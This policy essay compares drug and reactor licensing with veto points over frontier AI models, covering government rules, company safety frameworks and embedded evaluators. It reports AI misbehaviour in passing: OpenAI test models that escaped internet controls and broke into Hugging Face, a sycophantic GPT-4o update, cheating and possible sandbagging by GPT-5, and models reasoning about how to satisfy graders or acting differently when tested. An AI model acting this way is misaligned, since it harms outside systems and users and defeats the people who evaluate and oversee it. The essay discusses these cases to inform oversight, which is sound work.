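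The administration has a reason to keep some of the tests secret, because a list of dangerous hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. A company could look up which encryption key length or computer speed triggered a review without learning how the government would then assess the product.

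### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
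- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord covers training as well as release, which makes it broader than most licensing proposals. But it does not describe any of these groups as able to stop a model. Trump called it "morally binding", and it created no legal duties.

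In early December the companies agreed to two deadlines. By December 31, each is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

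The fourth layer could become a veto point if a company gave its committee the right to block a launch. A committee that only makes sure managers fix reported problems might not receive the report until after the company has released the model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan large runs in advance, so they often know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold.

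Notification does not start a waiting period, and the developer needs no approval to continue training or release the model. But it must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a code of practice under which they send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model.

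The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

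These powers are more like the FDA's authority over drugs already on sale than its power to approve new ones. They work reasonably well for an online service but would do little about published weights. The Act also mainly covers models that a company places on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

The EU's arrangement still has two advantages over the American one in 2026. A developer can read the rules in advance, and the Commission can order a withdrawal without stretching a law written for another purpose.

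### Bills in Congress

Several American bills would require testing, but fewer would let an official block a model's release. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as one that would require evaluation of certain systems before they are used. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, outside audits and security testing of frontier models.

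The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a veto. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The department could stop a developer that refused to cooperate, but the bill sets no score that a model must reach. The bill would also require the department to propose a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing.

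The Center for American Progress calls two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address the gaps exposed in June. It wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict a model, with required disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that provision.

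Under Anthropic's draft, a model could go on sale unless the government proved its case, whereas a drug company has to prove its case before it can sell a drug. The draft would protect developers from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But if a dangerous ability is new, the evidence of imminent catastrophe may not exist until people are using the model. A court would also have to act quickly to stop the publication of weights.

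The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that it has not passed by then expires, and supporters must introduce it again.

### What the Constitution allows

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether the government could lawfully require approval before a company trains a model, publishes its weights or offers it online. They favor such a system and think it could survive in court if Congress creates it and writes the procedure carefully.

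**Free speech.** The U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects software or the output of a language model. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They think it probably does not protect the weights, because weights give instructions to a machine and convey no ideas between people.

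One of their main precedents is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged export licensing for an encryption program in the 1990s. An appeals court treated source code, which programmers read, as speech, but didn't extend that protection to object code, which computers run. The decision never became binding precedent, but the case is still one of the closest older ones to the order against Anthropic because it concerned export controls on software.

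If a court did find that licensing a model restricted speech, the government could still defend the system. Courts almost never let officials ban a particular publication in advance. They are more willing to accept a licensing system with four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a license
- a prompt decision
- a chance to challenge a refusal in court
- a burden on the government to justify the refusal

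The secret August framework would do badly on this list if it were mandatory. Nobody has published its standards, and De Mooy found no defined deadline or way to appeal.

A court would also look at what the tests target. The government has an easier case if it restricts conduct, such as a model's ability to break into computers, regardless of the ideas the model expresses. It then needs to show that the rule is substantially related to an important public interest. If it restricts particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, it needs a compelling interest and a narrow rule.

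Mark and Scher argue that preventing biological attacks could meet the stricter test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let the government bar a group from giving even peaceful training to designated terrorist organizations. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher are less confident that every court would accept the more abstract risk that people lose control of AI.

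**Authority from Congress.** In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI is such a question. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write voluntary standards but can't enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require reports from developers, is meant to secure supplies for national defense and gives weak support for blocking a release.

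The June order partly avoided this problem because Congress has given the Commerce Department broad power over exports and exempted most of its export decisions from ordinary court review. A constitutional challenge would still be possible. A court might also doubt that Congress meant to let the department use its export power to decide which models Americans can use.

A major federal rule ordinarily goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. These steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. The paperwork law that limited the FDA's software pilot could add further delay. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt an AI regulator from many of these steps. That would make the rules easier to update, but it would give developers and the public less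 chance to find mistakes in them.

### What companies let their own reviewers stop

Developers make most decisions before a model's release, under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. The three leading American developers all set capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses one, but they differ in who can stop a model.

**OpenAI.** Version 2 of the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "high" level in one of these areas, it needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "critical" level, it needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a person they designate makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

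OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired in 2025 by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the framework would allow it. The committee's power to stop a training run is less explicit.

**Anthropic.** Under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had adequate safeguards for further training or release. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic created the trust to choose a majority of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Neither the board nor the trust had to approve each decision, though the board could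 use its ordinary authority over the two executives.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its commitment to stop training if its safeguards fell short. It argued that if one developer paused, less careful competitors could set the pace of development. The revision shows that a company can remove its own veto point by changing its own policy.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a company body to accept the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are low enough, before general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. The September 2025 version extended this kind of review to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. The February 2025 version named several internal councils that might do the review. The councils are made up of the company's own people, and Google's senior executives have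 authority over them.

These frameworks can apply earlier in a model's development than any US government power, during training or internal deployment. They are also easier to override. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements in some circumstances if a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Formal authority over executives may also fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal then left the board. The episode showed how hard it can be for directors to enforce a decision that employees and investors oppose, although the dispute was not over whether to release a particular model.

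### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

The next month, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works on an agreed subject and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

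None of these evaluators can veto a training run, internal deployment or release. They can see evidence much earlier than outsiders, and such early access was a large part of what the NRC gained by placing resident inspectors at reactors. But a resident inspector or bank examiner who finds a serious problem can take it to an agency that can order the company to stop. An AI evaluator has to persuade the company or publish a warning, possibly with important evidence removed.

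### What makes an internal reviewer independent

Drug trials and reactors also rely on reviewers who work within or alongside the organization they check. The table compares these arrangements with those at the AI companies.

| Body | What it can stop | Who can overrule it | Main support for its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | A human trial, before or after it starts | No official of the institution can approve a trial that the board has refused | Federal rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
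| Data monitoring board | Nothing directly, but it can recommend ending a trial | The trial's sponsor | Access to results that the sponsor can't see |
| Reactor safety review committee | Usually nothing directly, because it advises managers | The plant's managers | Required reviews and records that NRC inspectors can read |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A release | The nonprofit board to which it belongs | Outside directors and commitments to state officials |
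| Anthropic's board | Any company decision, though it need not approve each one | Shareholders, within limits | A trust that can choose most directors |
| Google DeepMind's review councils | General release and some internal uses at high capability levels | Google's senior executives | No guarantee from outside the company |

FDA rules require an institutional review board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review. A hospital's managers can cancel a trial that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has refused.

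These rules don't stop a sponsor from looking for a lenient board. In an undercover test reported in 2009, the U.S. Government Accountability Office submitted a fictitious trial of a surgical gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, and one board member called it the riskiest thing they had ever seen. The third, Coast IRB, approved it, and the company closed later that year. AI developers that choose their own auditors under the White House Accord could likewise look for lenient ones.

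In many large trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug. A data monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, reviews the results by treatment group while the trial is running. The sponsor normally doesn't see these results, so it can't be tempted to change the trial or explain away a bad trend. The board's charter sets out when it will review the data and what would justify stopping the trial.

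In 2006, Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 patients. It had spent around $800 million developing the drug, and on November 30 its chief executive described it to investors as one of the most important of its generation. Two days later, the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping because 82 patients taking torcetrapib with an older cholesterol drug had died, compared with 51 taking the older drug alone. Pfizer ended the trial that day and abandoned the drug.

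A recommendation can be nearly as strong as a veto when ignoring it would be indefensible. The board had no legal power to make Pfizer stop, but it had an agreed test for excess deaths and a comparison group that made the result hard to dispute. Pfizer also knew that the FDA could impose a clinical hold, ethics boards could withdraw their approval and injured patients could sue.

AI evaluators have some of the same access, but they rarely have an agreed result that would require the developer to stop. They also lack a clean comparison like the two groups in Pfizer's trial. A developer could address the first problem by writing stopping rules before a training run or limited release and letting the evaluators, rather than the team building the model, decide whether the results meet them.

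**Reactor safety review committees.** Nuclear plants have traditionally had a committee of their own managers and engineers to review tests, changes and unusual events, plus a more independent group that reports to senior executives. Under standard license conditions from the 1970s and 1980s, the plant's top manager could overrule the plant committee and act quickly, but the committee had to notify senior executives and the independent group of the disagreement in writing.

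That didn't guarantee the committees would notice a problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure water. The plant's managers and internal reviewers had missed or explained away signs of the leak for years, and so had the NRC. The reviewers had access to the plant and a duty to examine safety, but they shared the managers' belief that the deposits were harmless.

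An AI company could combine the best features of these bodies without waiting for Congress. It could bar executives from approving a launch that its safety committee had rejected, give outside members direct access to test results, and send any disagreement to the full board in writing.

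## Where the analogy fails for models that change continuously

A regulator or safety committee that can stop a model still has to know which model it is judging, what evidence would justify a refusal, and when the danger begins. Drug reviewers can usually answer these questions because of how the drug industry works. Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that make drug approval possible and check whether frontier AI meets them.

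| Condition | Why drug approval meets it | Finding for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines a new drug, and its molecule stays the same | Weak; developers and customers can change a model in many ways |
| Identifiable firms | Each drug has a sponsor that files the application | Partly met; the main developers are well known, but many other companies adapt and deploy their models |
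| Tests that measure risk | Researchers know most of the likely harms and can estimate how often they occur | Weak; some possible harms have never happened |
| Visible testing | Sponsors register their trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Weak; developers keep much of their testing private |
| Visible development | Insurers pay only for recognized drugs, so few companies could sell one in secret | Uncertain; large training runs need large data centers, but small or foreign projects are harder to see |
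| A manageable industry | Few companies work on any one disease, and doctors control prescriptions | Uncertain; high costs favor a few developers, but cheaper methods could add many more |

Carpenter and Ezell consider two obstacles the most serious. A regulator would struggle to enforce its rules on testing, development and release, and there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but they don't call such approval impossible.

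Regulation helped create some of the conditions that staged licensing depends on. Outsiders know which drugs are in human trials partly because sponsors have to file an investigational new drug application. A duty to register large training runs could make AI development visible in the same way. The drug system also took decades to build. A 1906 law let federal officials act against a medicine only after it was on sale, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Developing AI regulation that slowly would be dangerous if a catastrophic failure came first.

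Finding the main firms is the easiest part in 2026. The six companies that signed the White House Accord include most of the leading American developers. The companies that build products on their models are harder to supervise. A software firm might connect a model to its customers' bank accounts and choose its own safeguards without knowing how the developer trained or tested it. A doctor who prescribes an approved drug is in a similar position, but can lose their license and be sued for malpractice.

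Outside reviewers are also scarce. Carpenter and Ezell point to banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. METR has six people with employee-like access to Anthropic. There are thousands of banks and only a handful of frontier developers, so AI would need far fewer examiners. A government could fix the shortage by hiring them.

### Deciding what counts as the same model

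Ibuprofen has the same molecular structure today as when researchers first tested it. What an AI model does depends on several things that can change separately:

- the weights, which change when a developer or customer trains the model further, a process called fine-tuning
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message
- the tools it can use, such as a web browser or a payment system
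- the surrounding software, which may let it work on long tasks or run many copies at once

A change to a model's weights, tools or instructions can alter the risk. For example, a model that could only explain how to move money can move it once it is connected to a payment system, even though its weights haven't changed. A regulator that approved only the weights would miss that difference, but one that treated every new tool or instruction as a new model would have more reviews than it could handle.

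Whether everyone uses the same product also affects how much a regulator can learn after approval. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. When customers run a model with different instructions, tools and fine-tuning, a failure at one company is weaker evidence about the others.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

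According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as an extra reward in training, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

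The company checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

- **Automated tests** of skills such as math and coding, and of the model's behavior, generally gave good results.
- **Hands-on testing** by experienced staff led some of them to report that the model "felt" slightly off.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but those tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.

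None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial was especially unlikely to catch it, because it measured whether people liked the model, and the fault was that the model was too agreeable. Similarly, the trials for some drugs the FDA rejected measured something that did not reflect a clear benefit to patients.

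OpenAI's testers raised doubts about the update but had no power to veto it. The company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely.

A change control rule might not have stopped the update either. OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have put the update in a low-risk class. Southern California Edison made a similar judgment when it decided that San Onofre's new steam generators needed no license amendment. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch." Taken literally, that would mean a full review for every update, and the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

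A more practical answer to the identity problem is to test each new version against a fixed, approved version and setup, as medical software makers do under a change control plan. This would have caught the April update only if the tests had covered sycophancy, so the regulator has to add tests as new faults appear. The developer should also release updates gradually so that a fault nobody tested for reaches fewer people.

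Some changes also need to take effect before anyone reviews them. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the harm while it prepared to restore the old version. If every new prompt had needed approval, users would have had the faulty version for longer. For the same reason, the FDA lets drug companies strengthen a warning immediately.

### Slow reviews and fast releases

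Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported that Neon replaced another Gemini 4 model, Argon, in Google's Gemini app. At four models every seven weeks, Google would release about 25 during a ten-month drug review.

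But most of those releases would not need a full review. Neon scored only one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index, and its main advantages were that it was faster and cost about 17 percent less per task. A release like that is more like a drug maker's new factory than a new drug. Major models can take longer. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that Google had still not released its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had planned to release in June.

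A more serious problem is how fast the best models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this with a time horizon, the length of task at which a model has a 50 percent chance of success. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time.

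In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that the leading time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 2.8 times (10 ÷ 3.6) during a ten-month review, growing by a factor of about 7 (2^2.8). The table repeats the calculation for other reviews.

| Review | Length in months | Doublings | Growth in the leading time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review before a first human trial | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
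| FDA goal for a standard new drug application | 10 | 2.8 | 7 times |
| NRC decision on the Clinch River permit | 14 | 3.9 | 15 times |
| NRC time limit for new reactors | 18 | 5.0 | 32 times |

The model doesn't change during the review, and the figures estimate how far newer models would move ahead of it. A model that matched the best at the start would, after ten months, have about a seventh of the leading time horizon, and many customers would no longer want it. A new drug rarely loses so much of its value in ten months, so a slow review costs an AI developer more.

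Tests also go out of date. METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, but by March 5, METR researcher Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the benchmark nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed so many tasks that it could hardly tell them apart. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a regulator took a year to agree on its tests, they might be too easy by the time it used them.

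A ten-month review might also end after the public can already download a comparable model. Defense One (2026) reported that the big AI companies' products are generally only a few months ahead of models with published weights. If that holds, refusing approval after such a review might protect few people, unless the rule also covered the developer that had published the weights.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time therefore doesn't mean that models become seven times as useful or dangerous in ten months.

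Progress also varies by type of work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend is strongest for tasks that a computer can check, and it poorly predicts other capabilities a reviewer might worry about, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

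The rate could change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate a ten-month review would span only 1.4 doublings. The recent estimate seems fairly robust, though. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. If it moved by 10 percent, a ten-month review would span between 2.5 and 3.1 doublings. The exact horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could more than double or halve them.

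A regulator can deal with much of the speed problem by doing the slow work in advance. It can examine a company's security, management and testing methods before a model is ready, much as an early site permit settles questions about a reactor's location. It could then review the model itself in weeks. A 30-day review would take less than a third of one doubling time, but it would need more staff than today's evaluators have. METR says its limited capacity may already force it to measure models late or skip some releases.

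### Harm before release

The FDA does its strictest review just before a drug goes on sale because most of the people the drug could hurt will take it only after that. An AI model can do harm before its release, either because someone steals it or because of what it does inside the company.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing hacking tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, so a release license would not have covered that model.

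Some of OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorized internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand its significance, and the company resumed testing after making repairs. A monitoring system flagged suspicious activity on July 19. As with the engineer's warning before Three Mile Island, the people in charge did not act in time on information their company already had.

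OpenAI had run these tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products to learn what the models could do. Testing for dangerous abilities can therefore be dangerous. A regulator that demands more tests before release could increase the risk unless it also checks how the developer contains the models during testing.

Internal use can also speed up the development of more powerful models. In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A veto that covers only release could widen the gap between the models a company uses and those that outsiders can examine.

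Reactors are a better guide than drugs here because a reactor endangers its neighbors by running, even if no one buys its electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore licenses its operation. The equivalent for AI would be permission to run a powerful model with access to real computer systems, including during tests. Developers might need that permission early, since the first signs of trouble at OpenAI appeared during training in May.

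Developers could reasonably object that requiring outside approval for every internal experiment would slow safety research. A regulator could avoid most of that delay by approving a company's containment arrangements once and then inspecting them, with the power to stop the work if the company broke them.

### What pre-release tests can establish

A drug trial can support a numerical claim about people who did not take part. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This holds only if the trial patients resemble the people who will take the drug.

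AI testers rarely have a representative sample of the requests a model will receive after release. They choose the test requests themselves, and the public will make many others. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in testing, the testers still don't know how often it will refuse dangerous requests that are worded differently.

An average failure rate can also be misleading. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards. An attacker can have a computer try different wordings until one works, then share that wording with thousands of people.

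Drug reviewers also have a good idea of what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and know what it leads to. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign reliable probabilities to the risks of frontier AI, and they expect some dangers that nobody has imagined. They compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to regulators' stress tests of banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

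The analogy is also weak because a model, unlike a drug, may recognize that someone is testing it and behave differently than it would in normal use. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had to consider whether the model was deliberately doing badly. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), another AI's review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating but helped METR conclude that deliberate failure was unlikely. METR still needed OpenAI's answers to a list of questions to become more confident that the results were not misleading. After the Hugging Face incident in 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had often reasoned about how to satisfy the system grading them.

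Drug researchers face a milder version of this problem. Patients and doctors may act differently if they know who is getting the new drug, so researchers don't tell them. AI testers have to hide from the model that it is being tested, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects that to get harder as models improve.

Test scores alone are a weak basis for approving a model. Reviewers should also see the model's reasoning, training records and reports from internal use. Carpenter and Ezell suggest adding trials in realistic but isolated settings and methods that examine a model's internal workings. Any of these methods can fail, but a fault that one misses may show up in another. Most of this evidence belongs to the developer, so reviewers need a legal right to see it as well as the power to refuse approval.

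### Taking a model back

Carpenter and Ezell note that the regulator can in practice reverse a drug approval by taking the drug off the market, though the dispute over Makena shows how slow that can be.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it much faster than a drug maker can recall tablets from pharmacies and homes, because the developer doesn't have to collect anything from customers. OpenAI started to release the faulty GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and began restoring the previous version the following Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. The government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 took effect at once.

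But the harm can spread much faster than with a drug. ChatGPT had 500 million active users when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, and OpenAI finished the release within two days. About 20 million Americans took Vioxx in the five years it was on sale. A faulty model could affect more people in a weekend, though most of them would face a much smaller risk than a heart attack.

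A fast withdrawal also depends on someone noticing the fault. Users quickly noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversations. They would be less likely to notice slightly worse medical advice or an occasional security flaw in code. Individual doctors had the same difficulty noticing that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. The developer needs a working copy of the old version, and going back to it may disrupt products that customers have built on the new one.

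A developer can withdraw an online service but can't recall published weights, so the standard of evidence used for drug approval suits neither. A reviewer can accept more uncertainty about an online service than the FDA accepts about a drug, as long as someone monitors the service and can shut it down without waiting for an appeal. Before a developer publishes weights, the reviewer needs stronger evidence than the FDA does, because a mistake can't be corrected afterward. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, so a review of an online release should also cover how well the developer protects them.

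Refusing to allow a model's publication does less good once other developers have published equally capable models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon reach comparable abilities. A refusal is most useful for the first model with a dangerous new ability, and even then it may only delay the spread of that ability by a few months. Software companies could use that time to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit, if the developer or the regulator tells them what those weaknesses are.

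## How strict to make each veto point, with a worked example

Refusing a model may give software companies time to fix weaknesses in their software, but it also denies the model to people who would use it well. A reviewer can err by approving something dangerous or by refusing or delaying something safe. Better evidence reduces both errors, but with the same evidence, a reviewer can make fewer of one only by making more of the other. For example, a regulator that refused every drug would approve no bad ones but would also keep all the good ones from patients.

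The public mostly blames officials for wrong approvals. Reporters can find the victims of a bad drug, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained in the 1970s that Congress had held countless hearings criticizing drug approvals, but he could not find one in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug.

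### The cost of stricter drug approval

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the harm from this caution by studying the 1962 law that made companies prove a drug worked before selling it. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the law was responsible, Peltzman fitted an equation to the earlier years, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation implied that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law.

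Having fewer new drugs would still be a good result if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors about new drugs, demand for them would have fallen as doctors gained experience. It barely fell over four years, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. According to Seidman's summary, patients saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition.

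The FDA disputed this at Senate hearings in 1973. It said the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years, which would mean the law had mostly kept out minor ones. Peltzman later answered that the agency's choice of important drugs was highly subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who led the hearings, objected to using sales as evidence of value, citing a drug that doctors prescribed often even though most experts thought they should hardly use it.

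Nelson had found a weakness in the method. Doctors who never learn that a drug is useless will keep prescribing it. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a 2016 reply to Peltzman, gives a reason to expect that doctors won't learn this. Without a regulator to judge trials, companies that run cheap, poor trials can outcompete companies that run careful ones, which leaves doctors with little good evidence.

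Peltzman's own check against expert opinion is also less favorable to his conclusion. In evaluations by the American Medical Association, he found 8 drugs of unproven effectiveness among 80 introduced from 1960 to 1962, but only 2 among 94 introduced from 1964 to 1970. He thought the difference could be due to chance. The 1973 article didn't cover drug safety, the law's other purpose.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, which had less cautious regulators. According to Seidman, Wardell looked at individual drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that British patients had gained more from early access than they had lost to side effects. He wanted earlier release with closer monitoring, while Peltzman wanted to repeal the law.

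Wardell's work had more influence at the FDA, which had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff members blamed one official who could block approvals and who believed doctors already had enough drugs. The agency removed some bottlenecks, and in 1974 a senior official retracted its earlier claims that Americans were missing nothing of value.

Peltzman and Wardell make a good case that stricter approval delayed useful drugs. They are less convincing on whether the law did more harm than good, since that depends on how many bad drugs companies would otherwise have sold.

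### Matching the error rate to the harm

Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial, whatever disease it is meant to treat. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated a separate error rate for each of 25 deadly diseases by looking for the trial design with the lowest expected harm to patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper with the same title. They add up the expected harm as follows:

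½ × (α*N*c₁ + *n*c₁) + ½ × (β*N*c₂ + γ*n*N*c₂)

Here *N* is the number of patients who could take the drug, and *n* is the number in each half of the trial. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting an effective one is β. The harm per patient is c₁ for taking a useless drug with side effects and c₂ for going without an effective one.

If the drug is useless, it harms the trial patients who take it and, if the regulator approves it, later patients too. If it works, patients lose out if the regulator rejects it and while they wait for the trial to finish. γ, set at 0.00004, represents the extra delay from each added participant. Each case is weighted by one half because the formula assumes the drug is as likely to work as not. A computer can then find the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total.

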